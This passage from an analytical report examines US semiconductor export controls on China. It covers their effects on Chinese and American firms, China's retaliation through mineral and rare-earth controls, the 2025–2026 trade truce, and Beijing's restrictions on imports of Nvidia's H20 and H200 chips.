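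Government funding changed the least. ITIF lists national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The 2019 fund came five months after the US put Huawei on its Entity List, but Bloomberg had reported in March 2018, before the ban on ZTE, that officials hoped to raise up to 200 billion yuan for it. Only the 2024 fund was larger than the earlier pattern suggested. ITIF also quotes the historian Chris Miller's estimate that in nearly every year since 2014, Chinese governments at all levels have together spent about as much as the American CHIPS Act.

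The growth rate of equipment spending did not change noticeably in 2019 either. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, buyers in China spent about $6.5 billion on chipmaking machines in 2016, $13.5 billion in 2019 and $28 billion in 2022. Spending doubled in the three years before the Huawei sanctions and again in the three years after. From 2022 to 2024 it rose by another three-quarters, to almost $50 billion, while spending worldwide grew by less than a tenth. Some of China's increase came from buyers stockpiling foreign machines before the next restriction, which does little to help Chinese toolmakers.

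Chinese companies' choice of suppliers changed much more. Revenue at Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, grew by about 36% a year between 2016 and 2019, and by more than 50% a year over the next three years. Crosignani and colleagues found the same shift across many industries. They compared Chinese firms on the US control lists with similar firms that were not, and the listed firms formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. The listed firms' total number of suppliers hardly changed, so they were replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones. They also bought more from firms in other countries. These purchases included lithography machines from ASML, until the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

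Before September 2020, Huawei placed its most valuable chip orders with TSMC, and SMIC had little chance of winning them. The sanctions left Huawei with no alternative to SMIC, which gave SMIC a rich, demanding customer that would pay the extra cost of poor yields. Subsidies had never given SMIC such a customer. So the sanctions probably made SMIC and the Chinese toolmakers stronger than they would otherwise have been.

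The sanctions also made Huawei a weaker chip designer than it would have been. With access to TSMC, it could by now be selling AI chips made on a 3-nanometer process. China would then have more computing power but less ability to manufacture chips. Free trade would not have kept China dependent on imports, though. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that American sales before 2018 also helped China develop competitive capabilities. The sanctions have so far helped the United States maintain a larger lead, and whether that lasts depends on how quickly SMIC can get past the limits of DUV lithography.

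### What happened to other listed firms

Huawei is only one company, and it is unusually rich and determined. Economists have studied the Entity List by comparing how firms changed after being listed with how similar unlisted firms changed over the same period.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined 149 firms listed under US export controls and found that revenue fell by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, relative to comparable firms. It found no significant effect on solvency and concluded that listing shrinks firms without usually putting them out of business. However, the study included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so any that collapsed quickly would be missing. It also could not detect whether firms had moved business to new, unlisted companies, which would make the losses look larger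 than they were.

The sanctions' effect on research spending is disputed. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that being added to the US Entity List raised research intensity at Chinese manufacturers by 16.58% the following year, partly through government subsidies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also found increases in research and patent applications among companies on China's stock exchanges. But *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), which used firm data from 2015 to 2022, found no increase in research spending or intensity.

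Huawei's research budget, measured in yuan, more than tripled in the five years before 2019 and grew by only about a third in the five years after. Measuring the budget as a share of revenue hides this slowdown, because the share rose from 15% in 2019 to 21% in 2024. That share is the usual measure of research intensity, but it can rise simply because sales fall.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that firms listed between 2013 and 2019 filed 9.9% fewer patents than similar unlisted firms, or 14% fewer after adjusting for how often other inventors cited the patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and the most inventive firms were affected less than the rest. This suggests that losing contact with American researchers caused much of the decline, and that a ban on goods alone might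 not have the same effect. American companies also became more guarded. Their patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with others, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025).

The strongest support for the backfire argument comes from an older policy. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses, after dropping 18 of the 77 product categories on its draft list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's research spending rose by 49.1% and its patenting by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361% more patent applications related to those products.

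BIS considered the 18 products' military usefulness, how much of them the United States exported and whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. The increase for suppliers may also have started from a low base. Still, Cao and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern after the later listings, when patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to sanctioned ones. Suppliers seem to gain from sanctions while the targets suffer, much as SMIC gained when Huawei lost access to TSMC.

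None of these studies measures how many good chips China can make, the thing that matters most for AI. A patent for a lithography part doesn't show that China can build a working lithography machine.

### What the sanctions cost American suppliers

If the controls reduce American chip companies' revenue too much, they could slow the American chip industry as well as the Chinese one. Crosignani and colleagues studied 156 American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its lists. The American companies' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to the market within 20 trading days of a listing, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their revenue later fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar companies, and they did not make up for the lost customers elsewhere in the three years after a listing. They also broke off 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers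 that were not on any list, perhaps fearing that these customers would resell the goods or be listed next.

The share losses may have been partly temporary. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a study of American mutual funds, found that the affected suppliers' share prices later recovered. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in capital spending, so the companies seem to have cut staff before investment.

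CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending at thirty leading chip companies. In the two years after the US added Huawei to the Entity List, companies that said the listing had affected them raised research spending by about 30%, the same as the others. After the controls of October 2022, affected companies raised it by 68% and the others by 27%. The controls are very unlikely to have caused that difference, because companies that make AI chips and chipmaking machines were the most exposed to the controls and also gained most from the AI boom. The study also chose its companies from the members of a stock index in September 2024, so it left out any that had done badly enough to drop out by then.

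The boom in demand for AI chips may therefore have hidden harm to American chipmakers. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to argue that losing the whole Chinese market would reduce their revenue and then their research. That could still happen if demand weakens, but there is no sign of it so far.

### Satellites in 1999 and supercomputers in 2015

In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts onto the list of controlled weapons, after investigations into technical help that American companies had given to Chinese rocket makers. China could no longer launch any satellite with American parts. The European company Thales Alenia Space then built satellites that it advertised as free of American parts, and China launched several. By common estimates, the American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to about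 40% in the mid-2000s, though a slump in telecommunications in the same period was also a cause. In 2013 it turned out that some of the European satellites had contained controlled American parts, and Thales gave up the product line.

Foreign competitors did much of the damage in that case. For AI chips, the companies that could do what Thales did are TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers, and American rules or allied governments restrict all of them. That makes the chip controls harder to get around, but only as long as the allies cooperate.

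The supercomputer case is closer to Huawei's. In February 2015 BIS blocked Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast and used Chinese-designed processors. Those processors came from a programme that had produced a working supercomputer in 2011, four years before the ban, though people often cite TaihuLight as a clear example of the ban backfiring. China upgraded Tianhe-2 with a different Chinese chip, a couple of years later than planned.

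The episode also shows that designing a chip is much easier than manufacturing it in quantity. TaihuLight needed 40,960 processors, and a government that wanted one prestigious machine could pay almost anything for them. DeepSeek's planned data center alone would need four times as many chips. In 2021, six years after the Intel ban, Phytium, one of China's leading processor designers, still depended on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips. TSMC stopped taking its orders when BIS listed Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations that year.

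## How has China retaliated, and did it change US policy?

Chip factories take years to build, but the Chinese government can put pressure on the United States much faster by restricting goods that Americans need from China or sales that American companies want to make there. It started mildly, with a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The complaint made no progress because the United States does not accept that the organisation can judge its national security measures. From 2023, China restricted an American memory-chip company's sales, required licences to export several minerals and investigated Nvidia. American policy did not visibly change in response until 2025, when China restricted exports of rare earths.

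### Pressure on Micron and Nvidia

On 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the American memory maker. On 21 May it used China's cybersecurity rules to bar operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. It said the products posed serious security risks but published no evidence. Micron estimated that the sales at risk made up about half its sales to companies headquartered in China and a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centers in China.

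China could restrict Micron with little harm to itself because Chinese buyers could get similar memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Chinese companies. That also limited the pressure on Washington. Micron's worldwide revenue rose by almost half in its 2025 financial year, as AI companies bought all the memory they could get. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House committee on China, responded to the ban by urging the Commerce Department to put China's CXMT on the Entity List. BIS tightened the chip rules five months after the Micron decision, but it did not add CXMT to the list in its large update of December 2024.

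China's market regulator opened its competition-law case against Nvidia on 9 December 2024, a week after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose technology links thousands of processors together. Stan (2026) reports in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* that the regulator approved the deal in 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret. The public conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and to keep its products compatible with rivals' hardware.

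In September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions and Chinese competition law. Nvidia says the finding concerns its compliance with the American controls. If so, the company cannot satisfy both governments. Chinese law allows fines of 1% to 10% of a company's annual sales, but the regulator had not published a final decision by 3 December 2026. An unfinished case may suit Beijing better than a fine, since officials can revive it whenever they want.

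### Gallium, germanium and antimony

In July 2023 China announced that from 1 August exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium under its 2020 Export Control Law. The Dutch government had published its own limits on DUV lithography machines a few days earlier. Gallium and germanium go into semiconductor components, optical systems and telecommunications equipment, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) explains. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and about 60% of its refined germanium. It extended the controls to graphite in October 2023, three days after BIS revised the chip rules, and to antimony in 2024.

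These rules applied to all countries. On 3 December 2024, one day after the American memory controls, China imposed its first mineral ban aimed at the United States alone. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the ban applied "in principle" to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and that China set stricter checks on graphite. China also threatened to punish anyone in a third country who passed these Chinese goods on to American buyers.

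China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States did limited damage. Chinese customs had already recorded no shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, so the ban mostly formalized a halt that had already happened. Prices rose steeply, but American industry needs only small quantities. The US Geological Survey estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cut American output by $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of GDP. Antimony also continued to reach the United States through third countries, much as American chips reached China. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months from December 2024, more than in almost the whole of the previous three years.

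### Why rare earths were different

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. This time it was responding to new tariffs that President Trump had announced two days earlier, not to chip controls.

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, let powerful magnets keep their strength when hot. Carmakers need these magnets for electric motors, and arms makers need them for missiles. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the strongest permanent magnets. Opening mines elsewhere is not enough to replace China's supply, because the metals must also be separated, and they are so alike chemically that this can take hundreds of stages. China also restricts exports of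 separation technology.

Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace than Micron's memory chips, which companies could also buy from Samsung. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these are much weaker, so the motor has to be bigger and heavier. Few factories keep large stocks of rare-earth magnets, and carmakers that ran out had to stop production. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week.

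This quickly led to negotiations. At talks in Geneva in May, both sides cut tariffs, and China agreed to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). The next day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American law. China objected and kept issuing rare-earth licences slowly. Washington accused Beijing of breaking the agreement and restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts. After further talks in London in June, China sped up the licences, and in July the United States lifted the software restriction.

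That July the administration also promised to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets. Nvidia had lobbied hard for this too, so China's pressure may not have been decisive, but officials rarely link a chip decision to retaliation so openly. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that BIS had been told to avoid tough new measures against China during trade talks.

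### The exchange of autumn 2025

BIS held back only until 29 September, when it extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed ones. The rule covers any company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies, counting all their stakes together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If one listed company owned 30% of a supplier and another owned 25%, the supplier would now face the same licence requirements as its owners. Previously, a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The rule closed that gap, but it also restricted thousands of Chinese companies at once, two weeks after the talks in Madrid.

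China answered on 9 October with export controls on more rare earths, the equipment for processing them, industrial diamonds and battery technology. The most ambitious controls copied American methods. China would require a licence for certain foreign-made goods, such as some magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. It would also claim control over goods that foreign factories made with its rare-earth technology, as the US does for chips under its foreign direct product rule.

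Officials would generally refuse military buyers, companies on China's control lists, and any firm at least half owned by a listed company. They would decide case by case on buyers that wanted to make chips at 14 nanometers or below, or develop AI with possible military uses. The rule could therefore have affected TSMC, ASML and other companies that Nvidia depends on. The part covering foreign goods was due to start on 1 December 2025 and has never taken effect, so nobody knows whether China could enforce it in other countries' factories.

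On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on "critical software", both from 1 November. Negotiators agreed on the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and President Xi Jinping settled it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States dropped the tariff threat and suspended the ownership rule and its port fees on Chinese shipping for a year. China suspended the October controls for a year, and in November also suspended the 2024 ban on mineral sales to the United States. EY's (2025) list of suspended American measures includes none of the controls on AI chips, memory or chipmaking machines.

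The two governments described the rest of the deal differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to effectively eliminate its mineral controls and end its retaliation against American chip companies. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* notes that this list of concessions was longer than the terms both sides had announced. Later events are more consistent with the shorter list. In October 2026 China was still deciding on rare-earth licences for European buyers one application at a time, and the Nvidia case remains open.

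### How long the suspensions last

Both governments have extended the suspensions by two months. Reports give different end dates because the original deadlines differed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the truce would run to 10 January 2027 (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). In November each side extended its own measures. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) gives most of the dates, and *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds the rare-earth controls. China's suspension of its 2024 mineral ban had been due to end on 27 November, later than the others, so the extension moves its end date to 27 January.

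| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US rule on companies owned by listed firms (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US measures against Chinese shipping | Suspended until 9 January 2027 |
| US controls on AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines (since 2022) | In force |
| Chinese controls on rare earths and other goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
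| Chinese port fees and restrictions on 27 American organisations | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the US military (December 2024) | In force |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |

Trade can stay restricted even when a control is suspended. Exporters still need licences to supply 16 of the 27 American organisations, though the Chinese ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements. The American ownership rule will return automatically unless BIS extends the suspension again, as Baker McKenzie noted when the suspension began.

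### The response to the November 2026 rule

The United States announced its restrictions on rented chips on 16 November 2026, a week after China had extended most of its suspensions and three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders, called for talks, and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion".

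This was stronger than China's response five months earlier, when BIS confirmed that the controls covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry objected to that step but made no threats. The charge of bad faith is harder to assess. At Busan the United States suspended one export rule but did not publicly promise to leave the others unchanged. China's complaint therefore presumably rests on a broader understanding of what the leaders agreed, which means the United States could follow the truce's exact terms and still lose China's trust.

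China had not carried out its threat by early December. The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing's summary of the talks did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Five days later China extended the suspension of its 2024 mineral ban, when it could have retaliated just by letting the suspension lapse. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry again complained about American export controls, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), but it announced no countermeasures.

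Beijing has reasons to wait. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, when they may extend the truce. The grace period for existing data centers lasts until 17 February, so the rule has not yet had its full effect. Both of China's January deadlines fall before the grace period ends.

China may also be retaliating without announcing it. Rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, and apart from soybeans, China has bought only a fraction of the farm goods it promised to buy. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step". This leaves China something to withhold if the US imposes another restriction, but it also makes retaliation hard to tell from ordinary delay.

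### Tit for tat, opportunism or a plan

China announced its graphite licences three days after an American tightening, its 2024 mineral ban one day after another, and its October 2025 controls ten days after BIS published its ownership rule. The timing looks like retaliation, but officials must have prepared much of the October text before the BIS rule came out. The controls came in several separate announcements with detailed technical lists, which China could hardly have written in ten days, eight of which were a public holiday.

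It seems most likely that China built its tools for retaliation in advance and then waited for American actions to justify using them. In May 2019, days after BIS added Huawei to the Entity List, Xi visited a rare-earth magnet factory, and Chinese state media hinted that the United States might lose its supply. China passed its Export Control Law in 2020, and detailed regulations for dual-use goods took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before the ban on mineral sales to the United States.

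China's retaliation is also partly opportunistic. China used rare earths against tariffs before it used them against export controls, and it brings mineral licences into negotiations with other governments. In October 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesman said China would help European companies get rare-earth licences and hoped Europe would help resolve licence cases involving Chinese organisations, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). US controls on chipmaking machines depend on the Dutch government, so pressure on Europe could eventually weaken them even if US policy doesn't change.

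The exchange looks less like Jervis's spiral than its timing suggests. China usually acted in response to American restrictions, but the United States imposed most of those restrictions for other reasons. BIS revised the rules in October 2023 because Nvidia had designed chips to get around them, and it wrote the ownership rule because listed companies were using subsidiaries to avoid restrictions. Trump's tariff threat of October 2025 is the clearest case of the United States escalating because China had retaliated, and it ended in a truce within three weeks.

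### Did retaliation restrain the United States?

China's retaliation apparently did not change US policy until 2025. The Biden administration tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, despite China's Micron ban and mineral export licences. China's rare-earth export controls did restrain the Trump administration. They helped persuade it to lift restrictions on chip-design software and suspend the ownership rule, and probably contributed to its decision to allow H20 sales again. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group (not the Hoover researcher of the same name) counts the "easing of the technology embargo" among China's gains from the summits. That may include the H200, which Trump approved for sale to China five weeks after the Busan summit, but there is no good public evidence that rare earths were the reason.

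China never got the United States to abandon the main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and the truce did not prevent the rule of November 2026. American politics seems to have mattered more for that rule's timing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known critic of the controls, had just resigned, and calls for tighter curbs grew afterwards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*. The administration may also have judged that China would not give up the truce over rented chips, and so far China has not.

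China's retaliation also gave arguments to both critics and supporters of the controls. Critics could cite closed car factories as harm caused by the controls, while supporters could answer that the US should not sell advanced chips to a rival willing to force those closures. After the Busan meeting, four Republican committee chairmen urged the Commerce Department to investigate particular companies, Squire Patton Boggs reports. Dependence on Chinese magnets is a reason to produce magnets outside China, but it does not show that denying China chips makes anyone safer.

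The truce may have damaged trust more than the retaliation did. BIS had justified the ownership rule on national security grounds, but Washington suspended it a few weeks later in a trade deal. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that other controls are negotiable too, and that threatening American supplies is the way to negotiate. They would then have less reason to believe that the controls are a narrow military precaution. But each government can now badly hurt the other's industry, which gave both a reason to keep the truce for a year.

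That balance may not last, because China's restrictions gave the United States a reason to build its own magnet industry, just as American restrictions gave China a reason to build its own chips. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output for ten years. The company plans to start up a large new magnet factory in 2028.

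## Why did China turn away chips that the United States had agreed to sell?

The United States also loosened its controls, agreeing to sell China the H20 again in July 2025 and the much stronger H200 six months later. Chinese companies were eager to buy the H200, but their government kept most of the chips out. If American restrictions had pushed China into making its own chips, one might expect renewed sales to weaken that effort.

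### The H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC he was content to let Nvidia sell the H20 because he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" and China would not be getting even America's third-best chip. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar case for the H200, arguing that Chinese competitors might put less effort into their own chips if Chinese companies depended on American hardware. This plan could work only if the Chinese government accepted that dependence. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that regulators then looked for ways to discourage companies from buying the H20.

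On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that had restricted Micron, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden functions that would let an outsider track a chip or turn it off. The regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and submit documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" was already mature. The statement gave no evidence that the H20 contained either function, and Nvidia denied that it did.

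In May, as DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* explains, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to make export-controlled AI chips report their location, which gave the regulator one real American proposal to point to. Cotton wanted to catch smugglers, but the bill also gave legal buyers a reason to wonder whether the chips might report other information.

Over the next few weeks, officials sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the notices advised most strongly against using the chips for government or national security work, by state enterprises or private companies. The advice soon amounted to a block on sales.

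In September the internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The ban did them little harm at the time. According to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), Chinese companies had thought the chip too expensive for its performance, though its price in China later doubled as computing power ran short. In November Reuters reported that the government had excluded foreign AI chips from new data centers that received any state money. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.

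### The H200

The H200 was a much more attractive offer than the H20, with more than six times its total processing performance (TPP). By January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered over two million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. The US government formally approved the sales, subject to a 25% charge, a cap on numbers and laboratory tests. In the same week, Chinese customs officials told their agents that the chip could not enter the country. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* also reports that other officials called in technology companies and told them not to buy it "unless necessary". The officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the restriction would last.

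By May, the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, but Nvidia had earned nothing from the chip in China. US licensing was probably not the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. In July he told Congress that there had been "minimal exports," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

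That month Chinese officials began to make exceptions, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, as The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 during the summer. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Companies could send those chips to Hong Kong, but it does not have the electricity to run them.

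About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, two anonymous sources told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Their combined computing power equaled about three-quarters of China's official national total for mid-2025. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales there at $2.4 billion for the quarter ending 25 October. That would buy about 90,000 chips at the reported price, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong would have cost $16 billion. Nvidia may not count chips as sold until customers can take delivery, or the sources may have overstated the number.

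By December 2026, between 20,000 and 100,000 licensed H200s had probably reached users in mainland China. The lower figure counts only ByteDance and Tencent, and the upper one assumes that all ten approved buyers received as many chips per company. Even the upper figure is only 5% of what Chinese companies had ordered. Some other companies bought from smugglers and middlemen instead. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (over $800,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. At Nvidia's price, the eight chips alone would have cost $216,000.

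### Protecting Chinese chipmakers

Chinese officials have said little about why they refused the chips, so observers have to infer their motives mostly from which chips they refused and for which buyers. Observers have proposed that the officials wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, feared another American cut-off, feared backdoors in the chips, or were bargaining for something better.

The desire to protect Chinese chipmakers fits the pattern best. Officials refused American chips most firmly where Chinese ones could replace them. They justified blocking the H20 partly by claiming that Chinese processors had caught up with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. Huawei's 910C was in fact well ahead in calculating speed, with about five times the H20's TPP, though the H20 had faster memory and better software. The H200 was harder to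 replace, especially for training, so officials made exceptions for training but wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that companies applying for H200s had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. In January officials had also considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a set share of Chinese chips as well.

Imports would probably have hurt Chinese chipmakers mainly by letting developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. Huawei needs companies to adapt their software to its Ascend chips, as DeepSeek did, and few would bother if they could buy all the H200s they wanted. Imports would not have taken many sales from Chinese chipmakers in 2026, because computing power was so scarce that they could presumably sell every chip they made.

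### Fear of another cut-off

Chinese officials had good reason to think the supply might not last. Washington had already cut off the H20 once. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggested that American policy might harden again. Within days, BIS restricted rented chips.

Yet this fear can't explain the refusal by itself. Chips keep working after a new ban, so a country that expects one should buy as many as it can beforehand, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024. According to The Decoder's *China expected to approve Nvidia H200 imports this quarter after initial hesitation* (2026), officials instead wanted to stop companies from stockpiling H200s too early. The fear makes more sense as a reason to protect Chinese chipmakers, since officials who expected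 the United States to cut off supplies again would need a Chinese industry to exist when it did. The chips in Hong Kong could serve as a reserve in the meantime, because Beijing can let them in at any time, but no official has described them that way.

### Fear of backdoors

The security argument had slightly more basis than the regulator's statement suggested. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Those trackers were not inside the chips, and the shipments were not legal sales to China. But the H200 licences require every chip to pass through the United States on its way from Taiwan to China, and a suspicious Chinese official could imagine someone tampering with it during the US stop.

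Security worries explain the restrictions on state bodies better than those on private companies. Bloomberg expected China to approve the H200 for commercial use, but reported that the military, government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure would remain barred. In the same month as the customs block, China also prohibited a range of foreign cybersecurity software, according to MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026).

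But reserving the H200 for training China's best models would be odd if officials really thought the United States could switch it off. Parts of the Chinese state did not seem worried either. A Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices and other documents, reposted as *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion* (2026), found over $3 billion of planned and completed projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, some backed by local governments. The military-linked Northwestern Polytechnical University reportedly bought several H200s. Asked about this, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of the case and condemned the United States for "unjustifiably suppressing Chinese institutions", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

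### Bargaining

Some experts read the H200 block as an attempt to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. China had a precedent for this, because Trump offered the H200 four months after China turned away the H20. The timing of other moves also suggests bargaining. The regulator summoned Nvidia days after trade talks in Stockholm, and the customs block came a few months before Trump was due to visit Beijing. Because the ban was unannounced, China could easily lift it in return for a concession.

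However, Huang had lobbied hard for the H200, and nobody has shown that China's refusal of the H20 led to the better offer. The tactic did not work a second time. China held out against large-scale H200 imports for at least ten months, while its own companies were short of computing power, but the United States still did not approve Nvidia's B300 and instead tightened the rules on renting chips. Bargaining may explain some of the timing and why Beijing kept its orders vague, but a government that mainly wanted better chips would probably have accepted the H200s while it pressed for more.

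### Whether new sales could reverse the turn to Chinese chips

Chinese companies would go back to Nvidia quickly if they could. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation chip weak enough to export, for more than $35 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts total Chinese orders at over six million, at least twice as many as Nvidia expects to make for the whole world in 2027. These three companies seem to have bought Chinese chips because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's.

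While the United States was offering chips, the Chinese government required companies building new chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, and its long-term target is 100%. The offers did not reverse China's drive for self-reliance, but they were poor offers. The H200 was a generation old, its sale was subject to a charge and a cap, and the offer depended on a US administration that had already changed its mind several times. A larger and more dependable supply might have had more effect, since Chinese officials made exceptions when the shortage became severe.

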